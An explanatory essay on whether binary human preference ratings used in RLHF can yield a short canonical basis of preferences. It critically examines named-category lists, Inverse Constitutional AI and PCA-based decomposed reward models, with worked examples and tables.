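# Learning a canonical basis of human preferences from binary ratings

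## What binary ratings record, and what a basis of preferences would be

Companies that build AI chatbots collect very large numbers of comparisons from people. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer. This binary rating records the choice but not the reason for it. Developers use the ratings to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards the kind of response that people chose. Careful analysis of the ratings should also show whether most raters preferred, for example, shorter or friendlier responses. Some researchers think it can recover a short list of nearly everything people care about in an AI's answers.

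In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) propose a list of 21 preferences, including clarity, accuracy and conciseness, and compare it to a canonical basis. In linear algebra, a basis is a set of vectors, none of them redundant, that can be scaled and added to produce every other vector in a space. "Canonical" implies that the set is the natural one, so another team using different data and tools would arrive at it too. This would be hard to establish from binary ratings, because each one records only a single choice.

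### From a comparison to a score

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) splits the making of a comparison dataset into three steps: someone writes a prompt, language models usually generate the candidate responses, and a person picks one. In the paper's example, the prompt asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response says yes, because a hot dog is meat in a split roll, and the other says it depends on what the individual believes. A person might pick the first response because they like direct answers, dislike hedging, or already think a hot dog is a sandwich, and the rating would be the same in each case.

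Four datasets supply most of the evidence in this field, and they differ at every step.

- Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) is a public website where users put one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote; it drew around 30,000 votes in its first month, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).
- HH-RLHF comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.
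- PRISM holds 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, steered towards values and controversy.
- Community Alignment holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, each choosing among four responses, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe how they built it.

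A binary rating does not record how strong a preference is. PRISM's participants placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. Binary ratings have to be derived from these scores, and a person who gave two responses 90 and 20 then has the same record as a person who gave them 55 and 54. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly because scores can be converted to rankings but not the reverse. The HH-RLHF interface also let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the dataset includes only comparisons marked above the weakest setting, which excludes near-ties.

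A rating also cannot reveal a preference for something that neither response offers. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of users who write that they are struggling with a loss, one of which would like comfort that draws on their faith and the other secular comfort. If the model that writes the candidate responses produces only secular condolences, the ratings will not show that the groups differ, no matter how many are collected.

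A reward model turns the ratings into something a training procedure can use. It reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, and developers fit it so that its scores predict which response people will prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own. Chatbot Arena ranks whole chatbots with the same formula, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language,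 Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each rating is the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and a vote for B moves the scores closer together by more than a vote for A moves them apart. RLHF then tunes the chatbot to write responses that score highly, so the chatbot does more of whatever the scores favour.

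The formula gives each response a single score for everyone. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 1, whether each of a hundred people would choose it 73% of the time or 73 of them would always choose it and the other 27 never would.

### Preferences as directions

A reward model first converts the prompt x and the response y into an embedding, e(x, y), which is a long list of numbers. The list has 2,048 entries in the small Gemma-2B model and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*). The model then often computes the score by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results.

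r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

With this linear reward, the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes w · (e(x, A) − e(x, B)), where the part in brackets is the pair's difference vector. Anything the two responses have in common, such as the language, the subject and perhaps the politeness, cancels out in the subtraction. The difference vector points from B to A in a space with thousands of dimensions, and w is a vector in the same space. The model predicts that people will choose A when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction, B when they point in opposite directions, and either with equal probability when they are at right angles.

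Luo and colleagues start by representing a preference as a direction. This is appealing because a few thousand weights replace a network with billions of parameters, and one can compare two people's preferences by measuring the angle between their directions.

A linear reward is limited to features that the embedding represents linearly. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their data, partly because general-purpose text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. A basis built from such embeddings may therefore lack an entry for correctness, even if raters care about it a great deal.

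### Two raters and one pooled score

A simplified example shows what a single score loses. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for how concise a response is and one for how warm it is. Ana and Ben both like concise responses and give conciseness a weight of 1, but Ana likes warmth and gives it a weight of 2, while Ben dislikes it and gives it a weight of −2.

Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of ratings from Ana and Ben and fits one reward model, using pairs that differ in only one of the two qualities. The raters agree on length, so its pooled weight is 1, but their votes on warmth cancel out, so its pooled weight is 0. The table shows the chance of choosing response A under each set of weights for three kinds of pair.

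| Response A, compared with B | Difference vector (concise, warm) | Ana | Ben | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concise, equally warm | (1, 0) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Warmer, equally concise | (0, 1) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| More concise but cooler | (1, −1) | 27% | 95% | 73% |

In the middle row, warmth has a pooled weight of 0, even though both raters care about it more than any other quality. The developer would find the same weight if nobody cared about warmth. As the last row shows, a chatbot that follows the pooled score will give Ana a brisk, cool reply that she would reject about three times in four. The developer could recover both raters' preferences by using two shared dimensions and a separate pair of weights for each person, provided the dataset records who cast each vote.

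Real preferences don't fit neatly on two axes. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) instructs an AI judge using written descriptions of four preferences: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. The impersonal description specifies a professional tone, but it also specifies that the AI should keep its opinions to itself and not lecture. Recording this preference as negative warmth would lose those last two requirements.

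### Three things that researchers call a basis

Vodrahalli and colleagues use "basis" to mean a list of named categories. They gave a language model each pair of responses along with the person's choice, asked it for the likely reasons, and grouped the reasons into categories. The term is an analogy, and they present it as one, since categories can't be scaled or added until someone attaches numbers to them. They leave that step, in which a weighted combination of categories would describe each user, to future work. The list is small if a few categories cover nearly all the reasons people have. To be canonical, it would have to stay the same if the language model, grouping procedure or dataset changed. The categories would also have to be people's real reasons, not just plausible ones.

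Luo and colleagues use "basis" to mean a set of directions in embedding space. They collect the difference vectors of many pairs and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. The result is a basis in the strict mathematical sense, with as many directions as the embedding has entries (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). It can express any linear preference because it spans the whole space, but 4,096 random directions would almost certainly do the same. The interesting claim has to be that the first few dozen directions predict people's choices about as well as all 4,096. PCA does not guarantee this, because it ranks directions by how much the responses differ along them, and responses may differ greatly in ways that no rater cares about. For the set to be canonical, the same directions would have to appear in other people's ratings of other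 responses. They would also need counterparts in other models, whose embeddings differ in length and in what each entry represents.

The remaining sense belongs to work on personalisation. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone shares a few reward functions and that people differ only in how they weight them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_uK · r_K(x, y)

The functions r_1 to r_K are shared by everyone, the numbers w_u1 to w_uK are the user weights of person u, and K is the rank, the number of independent dimensions the model may use. The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which infers a person's unknown tastes from those of similar people. Each r_k can be a direction in embedding space, as in the case of Ana and Ben, but Bose and colleagues also allow a small neural network. A basis is small if a low rank gives as good a held-out accuracy (the share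 of comparisons not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly) as a high one. It is canonical only if the ratings determine each function, which is harder to achieve because different sets of functions with different weights can produce identical predictions. The user weights must also predict a person's later choices better than a score fitted to everyone.

Even the number of dimensions depends on the rule chosen for people's weights. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. Ben therefore cannot put a negative weight on warmth, so the basis needs another function that rewards coolness, or functions that mix warmth with concision. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows weights of either sign, so one person can reward what another penalises along a single direction.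 The paper tests both rules on ratings from simulated users, many of whom wanted opposite things. With signed weights, one direction reached a held-out accuracy of 0.890, while the LoRe method, which uses non-negative weights, needed two to reach 0.888.

### Why anyone expects the list to be short

Vodrahalli and colleagues point to two precedents. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland showed that a modest number of template images, which they called eigenfaces, could approximate most photographs of faces when added together in the right proportions. This supports the hope that a few numbers may be enough to describe something endlessly varied, and that a computer can find those numbers without anyone naming them first. It does not support the names given to preferences, since an eigenface is a ghostly whole face rather than a nose or a jaw, and the templates change with the photographs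 used. The Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are closer to a list of preferences, because they have names and psychologists have found them with many questionnaires. But psychologists found them by asking the same people many questions and seeing which answers went together, and a tally of reasons over separate votes does not show which tastes go together in a person. A trait is also meant to describe someone across situations, while Vodrahalli and colleagues find that preferences shift with the topic. Humour, for example, counts for almost nothing in questions about computing and for much more in the arts. Both precedents are reasons to look for a short list of preferences, but neither is evidence that one exists for responses from AI.

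### Four positions

Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that 21 named preferences cover most of what people want from AI responses, both overall and across topics. Luo and colleagues treat the dimensions as directions inside the model that PCA can extract from binary ratings and that combine to express any preference. Bose and colleagues hold that people share a small set of reward functions, and that a handful of comparisons is enough to find the weights that suit a new person. The findings of Movva and colleagues suggest instead that preferences are specific to the dataset in which they were measured, since Reddit users reward the jokes and informality that annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM mark down.

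## The case for a short list of named preferences

Many rating datasets target "helpfulness", a broad notion. Vodrahalli and colleagues aim to break it down into preferences that people can read and developers can act on. They derive their 21 categories from nearly 5,000 distinct preferences and say these categories capture more than 89% of the variation.

### From 33,000 conversations to 21 categories

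The researchers began with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. They dropped ties and non-English conversations. They also dropped conversations with more than one turn, so that the reason for a vote had to lie in the two responses. This left 18,319 comparisons.

They then showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each question and both responses, told it which response the user had preferred, and asked for the most likely reasons. GPT-4o gave each reason a short label and one or more details. In one example, it gave the label "conciseness" and the detail that the response used a single-line lambda function, a compact way to write a small piece of code. GPT-4o also named the topics and described the kind of user who might vote this way, though the researchers did not use these descriptions in their analysis. After standardising the text, they had 4,469 different preference labels and 3,012 topic labels.

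Many of the labels meant nearly the same thing. The researchers gave GPT-4o random batches of fewer than 250 labels, asked it to put similar ones under a common name, and repeated this until it had sorted them all. This produced 230 preference categories and 74 topics. They kept the categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons, which left 21 preferences. Their list of topics also has 21 entries, which they call a coincidence.

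| Category | Share of comparisons | Labels in the category | Topics where it is most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.22% | 474 | Computer science and AI; engineering and technology |
| Thoroughness | 39.16% | 414 | Politics; agriculture and food |
| Accuracy | 28.53% | 248 | Sports; history |
| Concise | 15.32% | 28 | General knowledge; sports |
| Relevance | 15.13% | 202 | General knowledge; arts and humanities |
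| Engagement | 11.15% | 237 | Writing and literature; creativity and innovation |
| Innovation | 5.18% | 96 | Writing and literature; creativity and innovation |
| Practicality | 4.09% | 73 | Creativity and innovation; career and personal development |
| Informative | 4.08% | 20 | Natural sciences; sports |
| Diversity | 3.16% | 160 | Agriculture and food; social sciences |
| Comprehension | 3.14% | 119 | Social sciences; psychology |
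| Organisation | 2.92% | 94 | Education; writing and literature |
| Follows instructions | 2.69% | 165 | Writing and literature; business |
| Customisation | 1.71% | 37 | Agriculture and food; psychology |
| Concentration | 1.68% | 122 | Creativity and innovation; politics |
| Helpfulness | 1.65% | 41 | General knowledge; career and personal development |
| Humour | 1.38% | 15 | Arts and humanities; culture and society |
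| Context | 1.32% | 47 | Culture and society; politics |
| Environment | 1.30% | 30 | Language and communication; writing and literature |
| Direction | 1.16% | 92 | Health; psychology |
| Efficiency | 1.13% | 38 | Writing and literature; psychology |

The meanings of some names are hard to guess. "Environment" mostly concerns tone, "concentration" means focus, "direction" means guidance, and "diversity" means a range of options or viewpoints.

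Most comparisons have two categories, so the shares add up to 194%. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of that total, and the last ten categories together make up less than 9%. Vodrahalli and colleagues partly attribute the dominance of the leading categories to the dataset. Many of its questions are technical, and its chatbots range from GPT-4 to much weaker models, so one of the two responses may be muddled or wrong. This explanation is sensible, but it means the ranking partly depends on which chatbots were on the site. If both responses were clear, users would have to choose on other grounds, and clarity might rank lower.

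### How the list changes with the topic

When people ask about computer science and AI, the usual reasons for a vote are accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and engagement is nearly as rare as humour. In the arts and humanities, engagement, innovation, humour and diversity are all more common than in other subjects. The four usual reasons in computing still matter there, but each is less common than in the dataset as a whole.

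The meaning of a category can also change from one domain to another. In computing, "concise" covers compact code as well as short answers. "Direction" covers installation instructions and step-by-step explanations of code, while its general examples are about making decisions.

Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that one set of categories is useful in every topic, and that a single topic may need even fewer. But the same name can cover different preferences. For example, someone who wants short code may not want a short story.

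It is also unclear whose preferences are changing, because the analysis does not follow users from one topic to another. The people who ask for code may not be the people who ask for poems. Programmers may also seldom see a joke they could vote for. Some of the topics are very small. Creativity and innovation is among the top two topics for four of the 21 categories, but it accounts for only 0.55% of the data, or about 100 comparisons.

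### What the 89% measures

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 89% as a share of three different quantities: the "preference variation across individuals" in the abstract, the 4,469 unique preferences in the account of the method, and the original dataset in a caption.

The table's label counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, which is 62% of the 4,469 unique labels, so the categories do not contain 89% of the unique labels.

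The 89% figure makes more sense if each label counts once for every time GPT-4o used it. The "concise" category contains only 28 labels but applies to about 2,800 comparisons, whereas "diversity" contains 160 labels and applies to fewer than 600. The labels that missed the final list could therefore be numerous but rarely used. Each comparison falls under an average of 1.94 of the 21 categories. If these account for 89% of all the reasons, GPT-4o gave about 2.2 reasons per comparison, which fits the researchers' remark that most comparisons have two. The researchers don't show the calculation, so this is only the most likely reconstruction.

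If it is right, the 89% is a measure of coverage: of all the reasons that GPT-4o gave, 89% fall into one of the 21 categories. Coverage is easy to confuse with variance explained, which is the usual measure for methods like eigenfaces and PCA. To calculate variance explained, researchers describe each item by numbers, rebuild those numbers from a few dimensions, and see how much of the original spread survives:

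variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A category can have perfect coverage and explain no variance. If GPT-4o had given clarity as a reason for every vote, a list containing only clarity would cover every comparison but would not distinguish between votes or between people. Coverage also rises as categories become looser, and a category called "better response" would cover everything. Clarity may already be rather loose, since it includes labels such as "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery".

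The 89% can't be a share of the variation across individuals, because the analysis never groups the votes by user. It could find the same 21 categories if all users had identical tastes and voted differently only because they saw different responses.

### How the method shapes the list

The number 21 depends on the 1% cut-off. A cut-off of 2% would leave 13 categories, and one of 5% would leave seven. If the full list covers 89% of the reasons, the list of 13 would cover about 84% and the list of seven about 75%. Below practicality (about 4%), the frequencies decline gradually, with no obvious gap where the list should end. The researchers call the cut-off a simple threshold and don't argue for 1% in particular. The 1% cut-off also doesn't account for their list of topics, since four of the 21 topics fall below it.

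The researchers also supplied some of the names. Their clustering prompt includes a few examples of renamed labels, such as "brevity" to "concise" and "adherence to user request" to "follows instructions", and also gives "clarity" as an example. All three names are in the final list, with clarity at the top. GPT-4o might have chosen them anyway, but different examples could have led it to put some labels in other categories.

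The researchers required GPT-4o to phrase every preference as a wish for more of something, because a label like "conciseness" does not show whether the user wanted more of it or less. This rule makes the direction clear, but it can split one scale into two categories, as when a wish for a shorter answer becomes "concise" and a wish for a longer one often becomes "thoroughness". Other categories overlap. "Engagement with humour" is under engagement, although humour has its own category, and "relevance and accuracy" is under relevance. The separate frequencies of the 21 categories don't show whether any are redundant.

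Revealing the winner to GPT-4o matters more. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better when asked to explain the user's choice than when asked to make the choice itself. But if GPT-4o is told which response won, its explanation will focus on that response's strengths. When the clearer response loses, GPT-4o names a different strength of the winner, and the loss isn't counted against clarity. Clarity's 48% is therefore the share of votes that clarity could plausibly explain, and the share that went to the clearer response could be higher or lower.

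A prompt in *From Weights to Words* (2026) avoids this by asking a model why someone might choose A over B and why someone might choose B instead. Researchers can then use the votes to find out which reasons matter. The prompt also tells the model to leave out judgements of quality, such as a film having better acting. By that standard, accuracy and clarity might not count as preferences, because hardly anyone wants an inaccurate or unclear answer.

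GPT-4o was instructed to give "stylistic" reasons, which could hide the real reasons for votes that had little to do with style. For example, a user who thinks a hot dog is a sandwich may vote for the response that agrees, and GPT-4o may attribute the vote to clear writing. Accuracy still ranked third, which suggests that GPT-4o did not follow the instruction strictly, but accuracy might have ranked higher without the instruction.

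GPT-4o's reasons for people's votes are all guesses. There is some evidence that language models and people respond to different things in Chatbot Arena's data. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared human judgements with those of seven models and found that all seven diverged from people on length, on creativity or engagement, and on bold text. GPT-4o was not among the seven, although the smaller GPT-4o-mini was, and explaining a vote may be easier than casting one. Vodrahalli and colleagues defend the reasons by citing a survey in which people usually chose GPT-4o's reason from a list, but those people were also guessing why somebody else had voted as they did.

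The alternative is to ask the person who made the judgement. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants explained in their own words why they liked or disliked a response. A language model then matched each explanation to a list of common reasons, which included 25 for liking a response. People can be wrong about their own motives, but this method at least starts from what they believe their motives are.

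### Testing written principles against the votes

A guessed reason is more credible if it helps to predict votes. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, built their method around this test. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers work backwards from the judgements to the principles. They look for the constitution c that maximises

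agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p_o stands for the original votes and p_M(c) for the votes that a language model M casts when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of votes that match.

The first steps resemble the pipeline behind the list of 21. A language model sees a pair of responses and the winner, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers cluster similar rules and keep one at random from each cluster. To test the rules, a model applies each one to each comparison and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant. The researchers discard rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the best few, often five.

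They first tried this on 30 invented comparisons that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Given the recovered principles, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, matched 87% of the choices, compared with 38% without them.

Results on real votes were harder to interpret. AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. On 65 comparisons not used to write the principles, GPT-4o matched 68% of the majority votes with the principles and 73% without them. GPT-4o already tends to choose what most people prefer, so a good score on data like this is little evidence that the principles are informative. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the votes and had GPT-4o derive new principles from them. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed votes without principles and 66% with them, so the principles clearly carried some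 information, though perhaps not much. The researchers suspect that a few contrary principles can lead a model to reverse its usual choices more generally, so that it matches many reversed votes that no principle covers.

When Findeis and colleagues skipped the test and drew principles at random from the clusters, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval votes and from 87% to 52% on the invented data. The list of 21 was proposed and grouped but not tested this way, so the result should count against it to some degree. But one of the two prompts in Inverse Constitutional AI asks the model for bad traits that could explain the choice, which produces many rules that point the wrong way. GPT-4o would have produced fewer of these for Vodrahalli and colleagues.

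"Concise" is the fourth most common reason in the list of 21, but the test suggests that the longer response wins more often. Findeis and colleagues checked a rule to select the "more concise and structured" response on 5,115 comparisons from a newer release of Chatbot Arena data. The rule applied to 95.5% of them but matched only 42.9% of the votes. A rule to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1%. Brevity may well explain some votes, but a developer who had only the list might train a chatbot to be brief and find that people liked it less.

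The same checks showed differences between datasets. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant votes in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote separate constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, which shows that the dataset does record who cast each vote. The first user's own principles reproduced 93% of that user's 12 votes, while the second user's principles reproduced 83%, no better than GPT-4o did with no principles. For the second user, who had cast nine votes, the figures were 94% with their own principles, 80% with the first user's and 89% with none. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the researchers chose two users who disagreed and tested the principles on the same votes they had used to write them. But it does compare individuals, unlike the 89% figure reported in "Learning a canonical basis of human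 preferences from binary ratings".

Even a principle that predicts votes may not be the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues make no causal claim, and they accept that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well. Asking people whether they like a principle does not show whether it influenced their votes either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with principles grounded in people's own reasons. Participants who rated the principles one at a time showed no significant preference for either kind. People can evidently like a guessed principle as much as one with a human source, even if nobody voted because of it.

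### From a list to a decision

Suppose one response is more thorough and the other is more concise. Both qualities are on the list of 21, but you can't tell from the list which response a person will choose. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a follow-up to Inverse Constitutional AI. They used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with six language-model set-ups for each.

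They derived constitutions of up to 30 principles and applied each one in several ways. In one, a language model chose a response based on the whole constitution. In another, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The language model matched 64.5% of the held-out human votes and the majority rule matched 60.7%, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the shortfall must be noise in the human votes, since people don't always agree with one another or even with themselves. But the two methods also disagreed with each other in about 27% of comparisons, so the lack of a rule for settling conflicts between principles evidently affected many decisions.

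Clifford and colleagues then partly solved the problem by dropping weak candidate principles early and rewriting doubtful ones using examples where they had failed. This raised the majority rule to 64.6%, almost level with the language model's 65.5%, and cut the disagreement between the two to about 22%.

Models can apply the same principle differently. When two models agreed that one of the original principles was relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured only 72% of the time. A single model that repeated the task gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Rewriting the principles raised the agreement between models only to 73%. "Clarity" and "engagement" are shorter and vaguer than most of these principles, so two models using the same list of 21 preferences may still disagree about which response is clearer.

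## The case for directions in a reward model's embedding space

Anyone who scores a response using the same model and the same direction in its embedding space will get the same result, whereas people might disagree about how to score it on a named category such as clarity. Luo and colleagues aim to extract many of these directions from binary ratings without asking a person or a language model for the reasons behind them. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model because it splits one overall reward into many.

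They started with 550,000 pairs of responses from a public mixture of datasets. People chose the better response in some of these datasets, including HH-RLHF, and a GPT model chose it in others, such as UltraFeedback. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, then applied PCA to the resulting difference vectors.

### How principal component analysis works

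PCA treats the difference vectors as a cloud of points. It first subtracts the average point from each one, which centres the cloud on zero. To measure the spread in a given direction, it projects every point onto a line in that direction and calculates the variance, which is the average squared distance of the projected points from the centre. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components, until there are as many components as dimensions.

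In practice, a computer finds the components together. It builds the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together, and solves this equation for a direction w and a number v:

Σw = vw

The solutions for w are the eigenvectors of the matrix, which are also the principal components. Each v is an eigenvalue and equals the variance along its component.

Suppose there are four pairs of responses, and each difference vector has only two entries:

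(0.2, 3), (0.2, −3), (0.2, 3), (0.2, −3)

The chosen response was slightly higher on the first axis in all four pairs. It was much higher on the second axis in two pairs and much lower in the other two. The average difference is (0.2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), twice each. The variance is 0 along the first axis and 9 along the second, so the first principal component is the second axis. This component predicts only two of the four choices, no better than guessing, while the first axis predicts all four. Real data could look like this if the responses differed greatly in length but the raters cared only about a small difference in accuracy.

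### The link to Bradley–Terry training

Luo and colleagues expect the components to reflect preferences because of a connection they derive between PCA and ordinary reward training. Bradley–Terry training looks for the direction w that maximises

J(w) = average of log σ(w · z) − λ‖w‖²

Here z is a difference vector, σ is the logistic function and λ is a positive number that penalises large weights. At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero:

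average of (1 − σ(w · z))z − 2λw = 0

When w · z is small, 1 − σ(w · z) is close to ½ + c(w · z) for some constant c. The researchers also centre the difference vectors, so the ½ contributes nothing to the average. This leaves

cΣw = 2λw, or Σw = (2λ/c)w

which has the same form as the equation for principal components. They conclude that, under certain conditions, the learned preference direction lines up with a component. They describe the relationship as approximate, because PCA maximises variance while preference training tries to predict choices.

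The paper doesn't give a value for c, and working it out undoes the argument. (This check is not in the paper.) The function 1 − σ(u) falls as u rises, and near zero it is about ½ − u/4, so c is −¼. The equation becomes

Σw = −8λw

No component can satisfy this, because the eigenvalues of Σ are variances, which can't be negative. The only solution is w = 0, a reward model that gives every response the same score. The exact objective J has the same solution, because its gradient at w = 0 is half the average difference vector, which is zero after centring, and J has only one maximum.

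Centring causes the trouble because the average difference vector carries the preference signal: it records how chosen responses differ from rejected ones overall. If m is that average, M is the covariance matrix calculated without centring, and I is the identity matrix, the same approximation gives

(M/4 + 2λI)w = m/2

The solution is m, shrunk most along the directions where the difference vectors are largest. In the four-pair example, the solution lies entirely along the first axis.

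Luo and colleagues also state the problem with the length of w fixed at 1, which rules out w = 0 and makes the eigenvectors candidates again. But for small, centred differences, the best eigenvector is the one with the least variance, while the method keeps those with the most.

PCA without centring would not find preferences either. Reversing a vote turns z into −z, which leaves M unchanged, so the components would be the same if people had voted by flipping a coin. With centring, the votes affect the components only through the average that PCA subtracts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) includes this subtraction in its account of the method, which Hao Sun helped to develop. Scikit-learn, the software that Luo and colleagues used, also subtracts the average by default. For a given embedding, the components therefore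 mainly describe how the responses differ, and the information about what people prefer has to come from somewhere else.

### Weighting the components with a few examples

It comes partly from a handful of new ratings. PCA can't tell whether people want more or less of whatever a component measures, so Luo and colleagues keep the 50 leading components and their negatives. This gives them 100 reward heads, each of which is a set of weights that turns an embedding into a score. They then take a few comparisons that reflect the target preference and give head i the weight

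k_i = exp(−L_i) / (exp(−L_1) + … + exp(−L_100))

where L_i is the average of −log σ(w_i · z) over those comparisons, the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. Heads that predict the examples well get more weight. The new reward direction is the weighted sum k_1w_1 + … + k_100w_100, and it requires no further training. The weights are all positive, but a person can still dislike something, because the heads include the negative of each component.

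For a component w and its negative, the formula simplifies to

weight of w / weight of −w = exp(w · a)

where a is the average difference vector in the examples. The new ratings therefore supply the kind of information that centring removed. Suppose the four pairs above serve as the examples, and the heads are the two axes and their negatives. The first axis gets a weight of 0.386 and its negative gets 0.316, while the second axis and its negative get 0.149 each. The second axis cancels out, a small positive weight remains on the first, and the combined reward predicts all four choices. If the method had kept only the leading component and its negative, no set of weights could have done this. (These figures leave out a step that rescales the features.)

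The weighting rule comes from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which trained many heads on one model and reweighted them using one to five labelled examples. Lee and colleagues judged each head by its number of errors. The Bradley–Terry penalty worked less well because a single mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head. Luo and colleagues use that penalty, but they rescale the features so that a few large differences don't dominate. They also average the penalty instead of adding it up as Lee and colleagues do with errors, so the weights settle as examples accumulate rather than concentrating on the best heads.

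Lee and colleagues warn that reweighting can't recover a preference the heads can't represent. This matters here because 50 components cover only a small part of the embedding space.

### What the tests found

The main test used the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, which Pitis, Xiao and colleagues generated with GPT-4 Turbo in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). Each prompt comes with two responses and two criteria, and each criterion favours a different response. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A criterion about nutrition and history favours one essay, and a criterion about the food industry favours the other.

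Luo and colleagues selected five types of criterion with more than 80 samples each: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. For each type, they set the weights using five comparisons from the test data and repeated this with 20 different samples. They did the same with 15 comparisons on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the overall accuracy with embeddings from two reward models.

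| Method | RPR, Gemma-2B | RPR, Llama3-8B | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained head, no examples | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Many trained heads, reweighted | 0.721 | 0.832 | 0.740 | 0.873 |
| Random heads (uniform), reweighted | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| Random heads (Gaussian), reweighted | 0.771 | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.868 |
| Principal components, reweighted | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.885 |

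The principal components did best in every column. But the single head doesn't use the examples, so comparing against it can't show whether PCA chose good directions. The random heads are a better control because they use the same examples but point in arbitrary directions. On RPR with Gemma-2B, they account for 72% of the improvement from 0.714 with the single head to 0.900 with the principal components. With Llama3-8B, the better set of random heads accounts for 36% of the improvement, and the other set does worse than the single head. A large part of the gain on the smaller model therefore comes from having a few examples and a varied set of heads to weight. The variety seems necessary, since the trained heads barely improved on the single head and scored the same regardless of the examples.

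Principal components beat the better set of random heads by 0.052 on RPR with Gemma-2B and by 0.056 with Llama3-8B. This makes sense even if PCA captures nothing about preferences, because responses differ a lot along the leading components. Five examples can therefore provide more information about those components than about a random direction, along which most differences are small.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. The two sets of random heads differ only in whether their entries came from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution. After scaling to the same length, they should behave almost identically, provided both distributions are centred on zero. But the uniform set did better than the Gaussian set by 0.077 with Gemma-2B and worse by 0.052 with Llama3-8B, so the random draw of heads may affect the results as much as PCA does.

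The random heads may also have been at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues mention adding negatives only for the principal components. When the weights are nearly equal, each component cancels its negative, and only the influence of the examples remains. A hundred random heads without negatives don't cancel, so they leave an arbitrary direction that could outweigh the examples. Adding negatives to the random heads would show how much of PCA's advantage comes from this difference.

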